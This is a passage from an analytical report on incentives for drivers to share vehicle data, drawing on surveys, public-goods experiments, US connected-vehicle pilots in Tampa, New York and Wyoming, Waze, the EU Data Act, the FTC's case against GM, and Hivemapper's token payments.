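Some people refuse to share data even when they see no threat to their privacy. To study this, business professor Rajiv Kohli and his co-authors interviewed 120 drivers, surveyed 333 and ran a field experiment with 324 (William & Mary, 2023). They concluded that drivers often feel they own their driving data, and that this feeling can stop them from sharing even harmless data.

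Drivers who feel that the data is theirs may refuse to share it, however well the operator protects it. The payment model of AlSaqabi and colleagues, in which almost all drivers can be persuaded to share if there are enough servers, does not account for this feeling. Kohli and co-authors suggest incentives that strengthen drivers' sense of ownership and control. For example, an operator could show drivers what data their cars have sent and let them delete it.

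*Consumer Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Data Privacy in Automated Vehicles* (Huang and Qian, 2025) reports a choice experiment in which people's choice of automated vehicle also depended on who owned the data, where the data were stored, and the extra price of privacy protection.

Giving drivers more control over their data could conflict with a reputation score, because drivers who can delete their records whenever they like can also delete evidence of false reports. An operator could let drivers erase their locations but keep a count of their accurate and inaccurate reports.

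### Why answers and actions differ

Drivers could say in a survey that they are "open to" monitoring, mean it, and still never get around to joining a programme. Answering a survey is quick and commits them to nothing. To join the American programme, drivers had to decide while buying insurance, then wait for a device, plug it in and drive with it for months.

The questions also differed. Arity asked about a personalised price without giving an amount, so respondents could imagine a large saving. Insurance customers saw an actual discount, which was small. The Dutch choice experiment, which stated the amounts, fits the observed behaviour better. Its respondents wanted 28 percent of a typical premium to switch, whereas the American insurer offered an average of 4.6 percent for joining and 7 percent later. Most people would decline that offer if they felt as the Dutch respondents did.

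Conversely, someone may tell a survey that location data are private and then leave a new car's default settings on, which share them. The insurance programme required people to opt in, so inertia worked against sharing. In a car that shares data unless the owner objects, inertia would make drivers look less concerned about privacy than they say they are. Surveys and take-up rates can each mislead an operator that plans to ask for data in a different way from the one studied.

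### Repeated choices and visible reputations

A reputation scheme has to keep drivers sharing for years, and a single decision to join is weak evidence that they will. Economists study lasting cooperation with repeated public-goods games. In a typical version, four players each get 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each token contributed returns only half a token to the person who gave it, so free riding leaves a player better off, as it did for Ana and Ben.

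In laboratory public goods games, players usually start by contributing about half of their tokens and give less as the rounds go on. Many cooperate at first but cut back when they see others free riding. Contributions tend to hold up better when players can see who gave what and reward or punish them for it. This supports the basic idea of reputation, but the games last about an hour and involve a few people who can follow one another's choices. Drivers can't see what other drivers choose, so free riding might discourage others less on the road, and a good example would also have less effect.

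None of the driver studies above tests the effect of a reputation for sharing traffic data. The insurance programme comes closest, because it gave drivers a score that affected how they were later treated. But the score measured how they drove, no other driver saw it, and the insurer collected data for only a few months. So the programme can't show whether points, badges or a public ranking would keep people sharing, or whether the novelty would wear off. Researchers who study data collection by smartphone users have also noted a lack of general evidence on how well incentives work in different settings.

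Payment might even reduce sharing if it displaces goodwill. Suppose 30 of 100 drivers share data because they want to help. A small payment attracts 10 others but puts off 15 of the original 30, who no longer feel they are doing a favour. The operator then pays 25 drivers and gets less data than it used to get for free. The insurance and choice experiments can't detect this effect, because drivers don't share data with an insurer as a favour to other drivers. In the Dutch experiment, the size of the discount accounted for 65 percent of the weight in people's choices, but drivers might respond differently if a road authority asked them to help prevent crashes.

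An operator could test this by randomly assigning drivers to groups that receive a payment, a private score that earns priority at traffic lights, a public ranking or no reward. It would have to follow them for many months, then withdraw the payment to see whether drivers share out of goodwill again. The trial would need about 900 drivers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in sharing from 15 to 20 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The Texas site of the V2X Accelerator planned equipment for 100 private vehicles. With two groups of 50, a trial there could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 15 to 39 percent.

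## Pilots, apps and carmakers that already collect vehicle data

Several systems already collect vehicle data on real roads, and they offer very different rewards. Three federally funded American pilots put V2I radios in private cars in Tampa, city vehicles in New York, and trucks and highway patrol cars in Wyoming. The navigation app Waze gathers data through drivers' phones. Data for Road Safety is a European data exchange between companies and governments. General Motors collected driving data through its cars' built-in connection, and Hivemapper pays drivers in digital tokens for dashboard camera pictures.

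| System | Who decides | What they get | When they get it | Scale and retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa | Driver | Toll rebate and warnings | After toll trips; during trips | 1,020 cars equipped, 651 drivers active in September 2020 |
| New York | City agencies | Warnings for staff | During trips | 3,000 vehicles, about half in contact each week |
| Wyoming | State and trucking companies | Weather and crash warnings | During trips | About 325 vehicles, no count of trucks that stayed |
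| Waze | Driver | Routes, warnings and points | At once | Over 100 million users a month |
| Data for Road Safety | Companies and governments | Other members' safety data | Continuously | A small group of named members |
| General Motors | Mainly the carmaker | Income from selling data | With each sale | Millions of vehicles |
| Hivemapper | Driver | Tokens | Weekly | Over a quarter of the world's roads mapped in two years |

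### A toll rebate in Tampa

The closest case to Ana's decision in the earlier game is Tampa, where private drivers chose whether to let a public agency put a radio in their car. The agency, the Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority, runs a toll road into the city centre. TollRoadsNews' *Participating Drivers to Receive Toll Rebate* (2017) reports that the agency offered volunteers a 30 percent rebate on tolls in the road's express lanes and expected to equip about 1,600 cars by May 2018.

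*Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation* (Zmud, Petrella and colleagues, 2022) reports how many drivers dropped out at each stage of recruitment for one pilot. A toll authority emailed its customers, and 2,420 expressed an interest. Of these, 1,058 came to an appointment, gave their consent and completed a survey. Then 38 of them changed their minds or turned out to have unsuitable cars, which left 1,020 whose cars were equipped. These figures start with people who had already answered an email, so they don't show how many drivers in general would accept such an offer.

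Delays made recruitment harder. The system that issues the cars' security certificates was late, and one member of the pilot team said many early recruits dropped out while they waited. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) also lists loss of interest during delays as one of the pilot's lessons.

In the first survey, 44 percent of drivers said the toll rebate was their main reason for joining, and 28 percent said they wanted to help make roads safer and more efficient. Most of the rest were curious about the technology. Zmud and colleagues couldn't find out whether the drivers who joined for the rebate stayed longer than those who wanted to improve the roads, because the later surveys didn't record which answers came from which driver.

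The rebate also rewarded drivers for using the toll road, so their earnings depended on tolls rather than on how much data their cars sent. In the earlier game, a credit for enrolling gave Ana no reason to share. Tampa avoided this problem because the radio, once installed, sent data without any action by the driver.

### How many Tampa drivers stayed

Zmud and colleagues' monthly counts show that the number of active participants peaked at 937 in December 2018 and fell to 651 by September 2020, a loss of about 1.7 percent a month. The pilot lost 21 percent of its active drivers in 2019 and 12 percent over the next nine months, equivalent to about 15 percent a year. The loss may have slowed because the least committed drivers left first, or because the pandemic changed who was driving and who bothered to leave.

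Given these figures, turnover alone wouldn't make a reputation scheme fail. If Tampa's drivers discounted future rewards only because they might leave, their monthly discount factor would be about 0.98. Even for someone who drives the road only once a month, that is well above the 0.74 needed for four trips of exclusion to deter a lapse in the earlier example. Drivers are also impatient, so their true discount factor is lower.

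The drivers who left may have been the most useful. In the later surveys, a smaller share of respondents drove more than 200 miles a week. A scheme that rewards distance would give those drivers the most, so it would be worrying if they left. However, only 53 to 60 percent of active participants answered the later surveys, and the last one was in summer 2020, when many people were driving less.

Privacy concerns don't explain the losses well. Forty-six percent of drivers said they were concerned about privacy when they had the radio installed, and 44 percent said so in the final survey. Over the same period, concern about false alerts rose from 45 to 58 percent, and concern about too many warnings rose from 5 to 23 percent. But the surveys didn't include drivers who refused to join because of privacy, so the figures are weak evidence about people outside the pilot.

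Drivers were also disappointed. Before using the technology, 74 percent agreed or strongly agreed that it would make them safer. In the final survey, only 23 percent thought it had. Some of this drop occurred because a third of the drivers were in a control group that received no warnings. If a third of the respondents came from that group and none of them saw a benefit, about 34 percent of the others did, which is still less than half the original figure.

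*Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) describes how researchers matched drivers on characteristics such as age, then assigned them to these groups at random. This was a good test of the warnings, but the authority offered the rebate to drivers in both groups, so the pilot can't show how many would have joined or stayed without it. The control group got the rebate but no warnings, so if its members dropped out at the same rate as the other drivers, the warnings probably did little to keep people in the pilot.

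Privacy rules also made it harder to tell who was taking part. The team chose not to monitor the radios live, so it was slow to notice when one stopped working. One team member said the system detected only 50 to 60 percent of the 1,000 or so radios between Monday and Friday. An operator that gave drivers reputation scores would have to decide whether the missing cars had broken radios, had stayed at home or had dropped out, because treating every absence as a lapse would punish many honest drivers.

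### Tampa's second offer

In the pilot's last phase, drivers who swapped to a newer radio could earn more toll money, up to $550. Zmud and colleagues report a 50 percent discount, while Robotics & Automation News' *Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority seeks volunteers to test connected vehicle technology* reports a rebate of up to 30 percent with the same cap. Over 1,000 trips, the maximum would come to 55 cents a trip, more than the 33 cents that American insurance customers seemed to want for being monitored, although few drivers may have reached the cap.

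Drivers who didn't want to continue could keep their old radios and still receive warnings, but the authority didn't give them the money. This is close to the design the theory favours for safety information.

Honda, Hyundai and Toyota joined for this phase, and the team hoped to reach 600 users. *THEA CV Pilot Participant Survey Results* (Novosad, 2022) reports that 63 percent of 96 respondents were at least somewhat satisfied and 13 percent were dissatisfied. Nearly half of the respondents had equipment from one of the carmakers. The results look better than in the earlier surveys, but the respondents had chosen to continue or to join a later version, and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

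The pilot ended in November 2022, according to Mass Transit's *Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority concludes THEA CV Pilot project*. By then, several team members had concluded that they could never add radios to enough existing cars and that manufacturers would have to build them in. Factory installation would remove the appointments and waiting, the stage at which Tampa lost the most recruits. It would also give the carmaker much of the control over whether drivers share data.

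### New York's missing taxis

A pilot can fail to recruit the vehicles it planned for when an incentive doesn't reach their owners, as happened in New York. The city's original plan, in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2018), included about 5,800 taxis, 1,250 buses, 400 delivery trucks and 500 city vehicles. By August 2021 the pilot had equipped 3,000 vehicles, including only one yellow taxi. Almost all belonged to city agencies.

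Ride-hailing apps had badly damaged the taxi business by then, and the pilot was limited in what it could offer taxi owners. A taxi earns nothing while a technician installs a radio, so an owner short of money had good reason to refuse. City agencies, by contrast, could tell their staff to bring the vehicles in.

The change greatly reduced the amount of driving in the pilot. The planners had expected each taxi to cover more than 200 miles a day, or about 1.2 million miles a day for all 5,800. The participating vehicles covered 12 million miles in all of 2021, which the taxis would have driven in about ten days. The pandemic accounts for some of the difference, but ordinary city cars also spend much more time parked.

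Even the equipped vehicles didn't supply data reliably. In a typical week, the control centre received data from about half of them. Each vehicle stored its records until it passed a suitable roadside unit, but deleted them after a fixed time to protect privacy. The limit was 48 hours at first, which suited taxis that would circulate through Manhattan all day. The team raised it to ten days for city cars, but about 500 vehicles still ran older software with the shorter limit at the end of the pilot.

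A reputation score that counted uploads would therefore have penalised drivers for working in parts of the city where they had fewer chances to upload. It would be fairer to measure how often a car uploaded when it could, but calculating that would require the operator to know where the car had been.

The U.S. Department of Transportation reports that the pilot collected 189,374 events, such as warnings to drivers, between January and November 2021. The city removed the exact time and place of each event so that nobody could use the data to track or discipline a driver, but kept relative movements, such as how hard a car braked after a warning. The remaining data was enough to study how drivers reacted, but not to study particular locations, as a traffic engineer would need to do to fix a dangerous junction.

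In surveys of city staff, 72 percent of respondents found the system's warnings at least moderately distracting. Of those who had heard the warnings, 39 percent were dissatisfied and 23 percent were satisfied. Few drivers replied, so these percentages are rough. Annoyed drivers in Tampa could leave, but in New York the agency decided whether a vehicle took part, so the size of the New York fleet doesn't show whether its drivers wanted to share.

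### Wyoming's trucks and patrol cars

Wyoming had to recruit companies for its pilot, which warned drivers about storms, high winds and crashes on Interstate 80, a mountain road with heavy freight traffic. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Deployment* gives the original target as around 400 vehicles, including at least 150 heavy trucks. The final total was about 325. Nearly 170 were heavy trucks, and over 150 were snowploughs, highway patrol cars and other state vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024).

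Trucking companies joined by signing a memorandum with the state, as *Partnerships Support Rural Technology Deployment Along Wyoming's I-80 Corridor* describes. They received warnings, but they had to install and maintain the equipment themselves, with help from the state if they asked for it. Garcia, Ureña Serulle and colleagues (2022), in *Connected Vehicle Pilot Final System Performance Measurement and Evaluation*, record several reasons why this was difficult:

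- One company that the pilot expected to supply 25 trucks pulled out because it lacked the vehicles and dispatch staff to take part.
- Many companies lease their trucks, so they couldn't drill holes for antennas without discussing it with the owner.
- Some company technicians installed the equipment differently from how they had learned to, which left drivers without sound or a picture.

None of these obstacles is a privacy concern, and a reputation score would not have removed them. A company weighs the time a truck spends in the workshop against warnings that may help only a few times a year.

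From January 2021 to April 2022, the pilot recorded 412 million routine messages. Trucks from partner companies sent about 106 million of them, or 26 percent. Vehicles belonging to the state and a project contractor accounted for an average of about 80 percent of the hours driven with the equipment. The companies' share grew over time, partly because some joined late, but most of the data came from vehicles whose owners were running the pilot.

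Garcia and colleagues could count the state's vehicles because each had a permanent identifier. The companies' trucks changed identifiers to protect privacy, so the researchers couldn't tell how many different trucks drove on the road in a month or how many stayed in the pilot. Pseudonym certificates create the same problem for reputation systems, which also need to recognize a vehicle over time.

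The pilot also shows why an operator shouldn't pay drivers per message. In January 2021, two highway patrol cars parked near each other set off roughly 90,000 stationary-vehicle alerts without anyone trying to cheat. At one cent per alert, they would have earned about $900. Across 31 days with similar faults, the system generated about 600,000 redundant alerts, which the researchers removed from their analysis.

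A large number of messages can also hide poor coverage. On 31 March 2021, a head-on crash near Rock Springs closed the road in both directions. Only one connected vehicle was nearby. The control centre heard about the crash eight minutes after it happened, and the nearest roadside unit had a warning a minute later. The simulation of Proof of Travel on the same interstate required at least five votes to confirm an event, so a report from that one vehicle would not have been enough to confirm the crash.

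### What points do for Waze

Waze, which Google bought in 2013, reached far more drivers because they needed only a phone. While the app is open, it automatically sends the phone's position and speed, which Waze uses to estimate traffic. Drivers can also tap the screen to report crashes, hazards and police.

With automatic data, a Waze driver gets a route and sends data on the same trip, so the driver doesn't have to remember a reward or trust the company to deliver it later. Waze has in effect reserved the service for people who share, as in the earlier theory of a single choice. Someone who wants live directions can't easily get them without sharing, and a driver who stops using the app loses the directions at once. Waze also had to get past the stage when too few people shared data for the service to be useful, and a map that works without live traffic helps with that.

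Waze shows manually reported hazards to everyone nearby, including drivers who have never reported one. It gives points for reports, distance driven and map corrections. Its highest ranks have gone to fixed shares of users, such as the top 1 percent in a region. Unlike a capped score, this gives drivers at the top a reason to keep contributing, because they can lose their rank if others overtake them. But only a few people can hold a top rank, and a driver far below the cut-off gains little from one more report.

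Drivers with high Waze ranks report more often, but this doesn't show that points motivate them, because Waze calculates the rank from their activity. They might have reported just as much without points. Some people report to warn others, some because they enjoy using the app, and some because they like to see their own report appear on the map. To measure the effect of points, Waze would have to hide them from a random group of drivers, or change how many points a report earns in only some places.

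There is better evidence that the reports are useful. Researchers at Iowa State University compared a year of Waze reports with the state's records and found that Waze covered 43 percent of recorded crashes and jams. It also reported incidents almost ten minutes earlier, on average, than a system based on vehicle speeds. These results are for the whole service, so they can't separate the effects of points, goodwill and the large number of users.

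Points also do little to stop a determined cheat. In 2014, students at the Technion, a university in Israel, created fake Waze users that reported a nonexistent traffic jam. Waze had no roadside unit to confirm that a car was there. Drivers can confirm or reject one another's reports, which helps on a busy road but takes longer on a quiet one.

Waze has exchanged data with public authorities since 2014. Cities tell Waze about closures and roadworks and receive drivers' reports and information about jams in return, with no payment on either side. Each side can easily share data that the other would struggle to collect, so both have a reason to continue. Drivers aren't party to the exchange, but they get better directions when the closure data is more accurate.

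### Companies that trade safety data

In Data for Road Safety, carmakers, map companies, and national governments agree to share safety data with one another, and those that receive data use them to warn road users. If a BMW detects a slippery bend, a Volvo driver or a road authority can learn about it too. Members share these data free of charge and only for safety, so a carmaker can't use them for advertising.

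The members ran a trial in 2019 and 2020 before signing a long-term agreement. In theory, this setting favours cooperation because there are few members, they know one another, they expect to deal with one another for years, and a company can't return under a new name after breaking the rules. If one member free rides, the others could hold back their own data, much as neighbours do in the theory of repeated games, without needing a numerical score.

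The incentives are still uneven. A company with a million connected cars contributes far more data than one with ten thousand, but both receive the same warnings. If drivers choose a car partly for its safety features, the larger company may also be helping a competitor. The European Commission found that public bodies still have limited access to private road-safety data. This suggests that reciprocity has not been enough to bring in every company, but it doesn't show why. Companies may fear losing an advantage, or converting and checking the data may cost too much.

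For the driver, this exchange looks much like the other carmaker systems. The company decides which events leave the car, within the limits of privacy law and the owner's settings. A driver's reputation would have no role, because the other members deal only with the company.

### A legal right to the car's data

The European Union's Data Act, which took effect on 12 September 2025, gives drivers back some control over the data their cars generate. It covers connected products, including cars. Users, whether they own, rent or lease the car, can ask for its data, and the company that holds the data must provide them free of charge. Users can also tell the company to send the data to someone else, such as a repair shop or an insurer. A company needs a contract with the user before it can use non-personal data, and European privacy law still protects personal data.

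The European Commission's guidance for vehicles distinguishes data that the car records or lightly processes from information that the company infers from those data with substantial further work. A wheel-speed reading is in the first category, while a sophisticated estimate of how well someone drives is more likely to be in the second. A road operator may want reports that are close to the boundary, such as an ice warning, which can rely on the carmaker's own software to combine readings from several sensors.

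In principle, a city could now offer a toll credit to drivers who direct their carmaker to send it data. Drivers would again decide whether to share, as in the game with Ana and Ben. However, the carmaker may charge the city reasonable compensation for making the data available, on top of what the city spends on the credit. Drivers would also have to make a request, and the insurance programme in the previous section suggests that many would never get around to it, even for a discount.

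The Act also bars companies that the European Union has designated as digital gatekeepers from receiving data through this right. Google's parent company is one of them, so a driver can't use the right to send a car's sensor data to Waze. This limits the power of the largest platforms, but it also keeps the data from a service that many drivers already use.

Public bodies have a separate right to request data from companies in cases of exceptional need, such as a public emergency. A flood might qualify, but routine work such as retiming traffic lights would not, so road authorities still need companies or drivers to cooperate.

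### General Motors and sharing by default

General Motors collected data on a much larger scale than volunteer pilots can. In January 2025, the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused the company and its OnStar subsidiary of collecting, using and selling precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles without proper notice or consent. OnStar provides connected services such as emergency help, and also ran Smart Driver, a feature that rated people's driving.

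The complaint alleged that General Motors used a misleading enrolment process for both. Consumers often didn't understand that they had enrolled, or that the company would share their information with others, according to *FTC Finalizes GM OnStar Order Over Geolocation Data Practices*, an account of the case by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. The recipients included consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals. Insurers use these files, so drivers could pay more for insurance because of data they didn't know their cars were sending.

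The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on these allegations. The FTC finalized the order in January 2026. It bans General Motors from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, the company must also get drivers' clear consent and give them more control over how it collects and uses their data, as CBT News' *FTC bans GM from selling driver data amid privacy violations* reports.

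A high rate of sharing by default may reflect consent, inertia or ignorance, so the millions of vehicles sharing data don't show that millions of drivers were willing to share it. In the American insurance programme, only about 15 percent of eligible customers completed the monitoring, even with a discount. General Motors reached far more people without such a payment because many didn't realise they had a choice.

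In most of the models in the earlier sections, the person who loses privacy also decides whether to share data. Here, the carmaker largely made that decision and kept the income, while drivers lost privacy, as Ana did in her employer's van. Paying the carmaker more would have increased the supply of data and made this problem worse.

A road authority that buys or borrows data from a carmaker takes on some of this risk, because drivers who learn that one company passed their data to insurers may doubt another organisation's promise not to. The case includes no figures on how many owners later turned off data sharing, so it doesn't show how large this effect is. But the order does limit collection by default in practice. If General Motors has to ask clearly, some drivers will say no, and an operator that planned on data from every car will get it from fewer.

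### Paying drivers in tokens

Hivemapper openly asks drivers for data and pays them for it. Since November 2022, drivers with one of its dashboard cameras have been able to earn HONEY, a digital token they can sell. The camera takes pictures as they drive, which the company uses to make maps for paying customers. Drivers receive tokens each week and generally earn more where the company needs new pictures. This resembles the approach recommended in the theory, which is to pay for scarce data.

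Drivers have to buy or rent a camera first, so they take a risk that Tampa's volunteers did not. Suppose a camera costs $500 and a driver earns 100 tokens a week. If a token sells for 10 cents, the driver recovers the cost in 50 weeks and is likely to recommend the scheme to a friend. If the price drops to 2 cents, recovering the cost takes almost five years, and a recommendation is unlikely.

This risk differs from impatience. A driver with a discount factor near 1 will wait for a toll credit of fixed value but may refuse a token whose value could collapse before the camera has paid for itself. After buying the camera, the driver may keep driving for a small reward because the money is already spent. Continued activity would therefore be weak evidence that the scheme could attract new people.

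By the company's figures, drivers had mapped about 10 percent of the world's roads after one year and more than a quarter after two. That is rapid growth for a network that relies on individuals, but the figures are cumulative, so they don't show whether drivers keep contributing. A road photographed once in 2023 counts as much as one photographed every morning, and the total would stay the same if every driver quit. A map can be useful when it is a few months old, but a traffic service needs a current count of the drivers on the road.

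The figures also can't show how much of the driving happened because of the tokens. A delivery driver who would have taken the same route anyway earns as much as someone who made a special trip. Changes in the token's price might help separate the two, because they alter everyone's reward while the rules stay the same. If activity fell soon after each price drop, that would suggest the money mattered. But the price can also rise when the network grows or signs a large customer, so the number of drivers may affect the price as well as the reverse. A trial that randomly assigned drivers different pay for the same pictures would give a clearer answer.
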